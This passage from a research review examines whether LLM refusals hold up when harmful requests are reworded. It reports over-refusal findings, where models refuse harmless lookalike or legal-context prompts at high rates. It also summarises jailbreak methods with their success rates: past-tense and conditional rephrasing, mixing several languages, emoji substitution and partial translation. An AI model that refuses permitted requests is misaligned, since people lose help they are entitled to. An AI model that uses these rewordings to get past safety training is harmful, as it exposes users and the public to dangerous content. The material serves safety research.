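where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight. This version missed only 3% of the long attacks, although it had trained on short prompts alone. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

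These findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users. Kramár and colleagues recommend pairing a probe with a language model that checks the cases the probe is uncertain about. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. They report that such a pairing can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

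The nine test sets vary prompt length, number of turns and type of attack, but not language. An unfamiliar language could be a particular problem because the second model checks only the prompts the probe is uncertain about. If the language's offset moves a harmful prompt's score only slightly, the score falls in the uncertain range and the second model can catch the prompt. If the offset moves the score far below the threshold, the probe classifies the prompt as clearly harmless and the second model never checks it.

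## Do requests that people count as the same also look the same inside the model?

Requests that people count as the same do not reliably look the same inside the model. A model can detect harm about equally well in a request and in a reworded version, yet refuse only the original, because refusal also depends on grammar. It can also refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Making a model treat more requests alike can lead it to miss fewer reworded harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones.

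### Asking about the past

The best-known failure of this kind occurs within English. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any got a harmful answer. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones. The first attempt alone worked for 57%. Under a second judge, which counted only specific answers, the success rate for the reworded requests was 65% instead of 88%. Questions about the future worked less often, for 61% of requests under the first judge.

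They also tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, along with ordinary conversations. Then they tested it on the other half and on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
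| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few examples were enough to stop the attack. Increasing refusals beyond 5% of the training data made the model no safer and caused it to refuse up to three in five harmless requests.

### The same request, or only the same answer?

Rephrasing a request as a past-tense question can change what it asks for. Someone who asks how people made a weapon may want instructions or history, and you often can't tell which from the wording alone. The change is clearer when the original request is for a piece of writing. A request for a post that encourages dangerous driving becomes a question about how people have encouraged it, which asks for a description instead of a post.

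The judge compared each reply with the original request, so a success means that the reply gave the harmful answer the original was meant to get. It doesn't mean that a reader would consider the two requests the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the attack worked well when the original asked for general knowledge, but sometimes failed when the original asked for something specific, such as a poem praising a particular event. They also tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it replies. The judge counted 78% of the attacks on it as successful, but many of the answers were less useful to an attacker. Some explained in general terms how to write an article without writing it.

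The study is good evidence that refusal training fails to block many ways of getting the same harmful information. It is weaker evidence that models treat requests differently when people consider them equivalent, because nobody asked people whether the paired requests were equivalent. The right response to many of these questions is a historical account that leaves out usable instructions, rather than a refusal or a full answer.

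### Grammar matters more than tense

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on Andriushchenko and Flammarion's guess that different tenses have distinct internal representations. Klerings and colleagues pointed out that the past-tense attack both turns a command into a question and moves it into the past. To separate these changes, they wrote each of 100 harmful requests in eight forms, including commands, present-tense questions, past-tense questions and conditional sentences about a hypothetical case.

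All 16 open models tested, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, were sensitive to the grammatical form of a request. Conditional sentences were the most effective at getting harmful answers in every model. Compared with commands, they raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts by 15 to 71 percentage points. Turning a command into a question also made harmful answers more common, and putting the question in the past tense increased them further.

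Klerings and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to separate harmful commands from harmless ones on similar topics. When they tested it on the other seven forms, its accuracy stayed at about 70%, the same as for new commands. This counts against the idea that a change of tense hides the harm. But 70% is a modest score when guessing gives 50%, and the stable score means only that harmful and harmless requests differ in a similar way in each form, not that the activations are close together.

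Refusal seems to depend on both how harmful a request is and whether it is phrased as a command. In Gemma 2 2B, Klerings and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that is more active on commands. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful rewording it had previously answered. Amplifying random features led to refusal only 18% of the time. Suppressing the feature on harmful commands ended 23% of refusals, but only 8% of the commands then got a harmful answer, so harm could still trigger refusal without the feature. Three larger models refused almost no everyday commands, so command form alone isn't enough to trigger refusal.

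The likely cause is the training data. In three public collections of post-training data, commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts at each stage. Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama 3.1 8B on one of these collections, using safety examples written either only as commands or in varied forms. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer within ten attempts.

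| Form of the request | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Present-tense question | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional sentence | 85% | 8% |

Varied training lowered the rate for conditional sentences from 85% to 8%, which they summarise as the fall in the worst case. But the worst case afterwards was 23%, for plain commands, probably because fewer of the safety examples were commands. Their main results for this experiment also leave out how often the model refused harmless requests.

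### Restoring the meaning without restoring the refusal

A purer test of equivalence changes a claim's form and then restores its original meaning. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) turned harmful claims, such as stereotypes, into questions, which removed the endorsement. They then added "Yes" to restore it. An open Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters refused 29.6% of the original claims, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by "Yes".

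The internal signal also recovered only partly. Turning a statement into a question lowered the activation along a refusal direction in 99 of 105 examples, and adding "Yes" recovered 63% of the drop. To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Xu and colleagues took 13 cases in which the model refused only the statement. They split the difference into a component along the direction from the question to the statement and a remainder. Adding the first component to the activations for the affirmed question restored refusal in 11 cases, while adding the remainder restored it in none.

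These samples are small and selected, but they show more directly than the past-tense study that two messages with the same meaning can differ inside the model in a way that changes whether it refuses. A fixed correction based on the 13 cases made the model refuse in 11 of 15 new cases, but also made it refuse 2 of 26 harmless requests it had answered before.

The pattern also appears in image generators when Xu and colleagues replace a direct statement on a sign with a question followed by a tick. For a random sample of 100 requests, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 returned an image for 78% of the direct statements and 91% of the questions with ticks. The gap was larger, 16% versus 43%, for requests they had selected because the direct statement failed in an earlier run. A language model, rather than people, judged whether the images still endorsed the original claims.

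### Meaning that the model has to work out

LASA, the defence that detects harm from a middle layer, should handle rewordings well if that layer represents what a request means. Yang and colleagues tested this with harmful prompts containing emoji. In one group the emoji were close in meaning to the words they replaced, and in the other the model had to infer the meaning. The table shows attack success.

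| Training | Meaning plain | Meaning inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 33% |
| SFT | 4% | 10% |
| KTO | 7% | 15% |
| *MPO* | 10% | 21% |
| ORPO | 3% | 4% |
| LASA | 3% | 11% |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their approach. If a model needs several steps to work out what an emoji sequence means, the harm may not yet be represented at the layer the classifier uses. Three of the four text-level methods also did worse on the indirect prompts, so the problem isn't limited to LASA. ORPO is the exception, perhaps because it trains the whole model, so refusal can depend on meaning that emerges in later layers. But the model might instead have learned to refuse strange-looking prompts, and Yang and colleagues report no results for harmless emoji prompts that would rule this out.

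### Several languages in one prompt

Many bilingual people code-switch, meaning they change languages within a sentence. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions of each MultiJail request into a single prompt. The average prompt contained almost eight languages. They measured how often the model answered harmfully, how often it refused, and how often its reply showed that it had understood the request. Each cell compares English with the mixed prompts.

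| Model | Harmful answers | Replies with a refusal | Requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% / 26% | 99% / 54% | 89% / 67% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% / 3% | 99% / 67% | 95% / 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% / 34% | 97% / 45% | 97% / 78% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20% / 47% | 94% / 52% | 90% / 85% |

Qwen is the clearest case of a safety failure, because its comprehension hardly fell while its harmful answers more than doubled. In the other models, some of the missing refusals are due to poor comprehension. These prompts are also unlike normal speech, and few people could read all eight languages, so it is hard to say how a competent reader would interpret them.

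Prompts that people write themselves are a more realistic test. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected prompts for image generators from people in the Global South, many of whom mixed languages. ShieldGemma, a safety filter from Google, flagged 2.13% of the prompts in English translation but not in the original mix of languages. Since it flagged fewer than 10% of prompts in either version, it missed more than a fifth of those it flagged in English when they were in the original mix.

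Which part of a request is translated can also affect whether a model refuses it. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided each of 190 harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content. They translated one part into Chinese or Spanish and left the other in English. In Mistral Small 4, the choice of part changed the refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points in Spanish. In GPT-5.4-mini, the effect was within 2 points of zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek mostly showed differences of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance after correction for multiple tests. The two versions mean the same thing to a bilingual reader, so an effect like Mistral's is a failure of invariance that tests with fully translated prompts can't detect.

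### Close, but not equivalent

Harmless requests can share almost everything with harmful ones except their purpose. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of a training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 8B from which another developer had removed most refusals, and trained it to refuse the harmful originals while answering ordinary instructions. Its refusal rate on the harmless versions rose from 4% to 71%. The rate was 45% for paraphrases that kept the least of the original detail.

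In Llama 2 7B, trained only on refusals, the harmless questions that the model refused had activations more similar to those of the cleaned prompts than the questions it answered did. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if training teaches the model to refuse prompts whose activations fall in a certain region, rather than prompts with a harmful purpose.

A simple model shows why this limits any defence based on closeness. Suppose a defence refuses every request within distance $\rho$ of a known harmful request $x$. To work perfectly, it needs

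$$\max_{x' \in E} d(x, x') \;\le\; \rho \;<\; \min_{y \in N} d(x, y),$$

where $d$ is the distance between activations, $E$ contains the requests that people count as the same as $x$, and $N$ contains the harmless ones. If the Swahili translation of $x$ is at distance 3 and a harmless English question is at distance 2, no value of $\rho$ works. Training that moves the translation to distance 1 solves the problem, unless it moves the harmless question just as close. A classifier can draw a more flexible boundary than a fixed distance, but no classifier can separate two requests once their activations are identical.

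More invariance can also raise over-refusal by extending the model's existing mistakes to other phrasings and languages. In experiments by Klerings and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B refused all of the harmful requests and 25% of the harmless lookalikes when they were phrased as commands. When they were phrased as conditionals, it refused 76% of the harmful requests and 8% of the harmless ones. If the model treated conditionals as it treats commands, it would refuse all of the harmful requests but also about three times as many harmless ones. Similarly, if a model rarely refuses anything in some language, training it to match its English behavior would make it refuse more harmful and more harmless requests in that language.

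Training on harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones can reduce over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trained their Llama 3 model with either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless requests built from the harmful training prompts. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the model refused almost 100% after training with the general instructions and 59% after training with the matched requests. The matched requests only partly solved the problem, since the model had refused just 17% before training. They also made attacks more successful, raising the success rate on three tests from at most 1.4% to at most 8%.

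Models can refuse a request more often when it comes with context that would make it seem more legitimate to a person. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small open models on harmless prompts about sensitive topics. Adding a prefix about a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on prompts about violence from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. The prefix affected Apertus, a Swiss model, much less in German than in French. Over-refusal can therefore vary by language, as failures to refuse harmful requests do.

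Requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate cause a similar problem, because the prompt contains the language the user wants to remove. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' refusal rates on this task differ substantially between Spanish and Chinese. The refused prompts had much the same sentence structure as the rest, so the paper attributes the refusals mainly to meaning and context. Klerings and colleagues found otherwise, but they varied the form of the user's request, while this study compared the texts to be rewritten.

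### Who decides that two requests are the same?

Tests of invariance usually assume that a translated request means the same as the original, and software translates most test sets. If the software removes the harmful intent from a share $t$ of the harmful requests, a model that handles every request correctly will appear to refuse only a share $1 - t$ of them, so a bad translation can look like a safety failure.

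Mistranslation probably doesn't explain the largest gaps, since the Yoruba failures that Anyanwu and colleagues found occurred with corrected translations. It matters more for small differences, and for languages such as Bashkir, where the translations were harder to check.

Automatic checks of equivalence can also be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of their 3,355 prompts kept its original intent, and it rejected 270. Almost all of the rejected mixed-language versions of harmful requests concerned copyright. The judge also rejected 24 unchanged English copyright prompts, which could not have lost any meaning. The filter removed every copyright request from the study, so the results cover a narrower set of harms than the original sample.

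LASA's attack success on MultiJail stayed at around 1.7% when Yang and colleagues switched between three translation systems. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one translator, but all three systems could mistranslate the same idiom or euphemism. People who want something illegal often use local slang, which a literal translation of an English test set won't contain. Miao and colleagues cite benchmarks indicating that culture affects how people express, recognise and judge harm. Oppong and colleagues tried to include such differences by localising African-language prompts, though the localised versions looked much like the literal ones inside the models.

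The next table lists four pairs of requests about prescription forgery. The third column gives the expected closeness of each pair, inferred from the experiments on shared concepts and grammar rather than measured.

| Pair of requests | Would people call them the same? | Expected closeness inside the model | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for forging a prescription, and a faithful Swahili translation | Yes | Close in the middle layers if the model knows Swahili well, otherwise uncertain | Refuse both |
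| The same instructions, and a question about how people forged prescriptions in the past | Only if the question is after a usable method | Similar in topic and harm, different in grammar | Refuse the first, and answer the second without a usable method |
| The same instructions, and a question about how pharmacists spot forgeries | No | Close in topic, and possibly too close for a crude detector to separate | Refuse the first and answer the second |
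| The same instructions, and a request that uses a local slang term for a forged prescription | Yes, if they know the slang | Close only if the model knows the slang, otherwise nearer to its literal meaning | Refuse both, or ask what the user means if the term is ambiguous |

A defence could do perfectly on pairs like the first, which are all that ordinary translation benchmarks contain, and still mishandle the other three.

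### Should refusal be the same everywhere?

The case for uniform refusal is strongest when the harm doesn't depend on where the user lives. Instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous in English and in Zulu. An attacker can translate a request for free, so a model's weakest language limits the protection it offers in all the others. Uniform refusal is also fairer, since Zulu speakers have as much reason as English speakers to want protection from fraud and abuse, and are equally entitled to answers to harmless questions.

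The case for local variation is that people disagree about what is harmful, and laws differ. Most safety training reflects judgements made in English, often by American companies. If a model applies those judgements in every language, it may refuse questions that are ordinary elsewhere and miss insults or threats that only local people would recognise. But following local rules is also risky. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, and a model that refused all criticism of the monarchy in Thai would enforce a restriction that many people consider unjust.

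Much of this dispute concerns place rather than language. A question in French about where to buy cannabis concerns a legal purchase in Montreal and a crime in Paris. An English speaker in Montreal who asks the same thing should get the same answer as the French speaker next door. One can allow for this by making refusal depend on the request $x$ and on its context $c$, such as the user's country and purpose:

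$$R(x, c) = R(T(x), c).$$

Translation alone then never changes the decision, but a different context can. This doesn't settle which local laws a model should follow, and the context is often unknown. Guessing the country from the language is unreliable, since Thai speakers live in London as well as Thailand, and it would bring back the differences between languages that invariance is meant to remove. When the country matters and the user hasn't mentioned it, the model can ask, or explain that the answer depends on local law.
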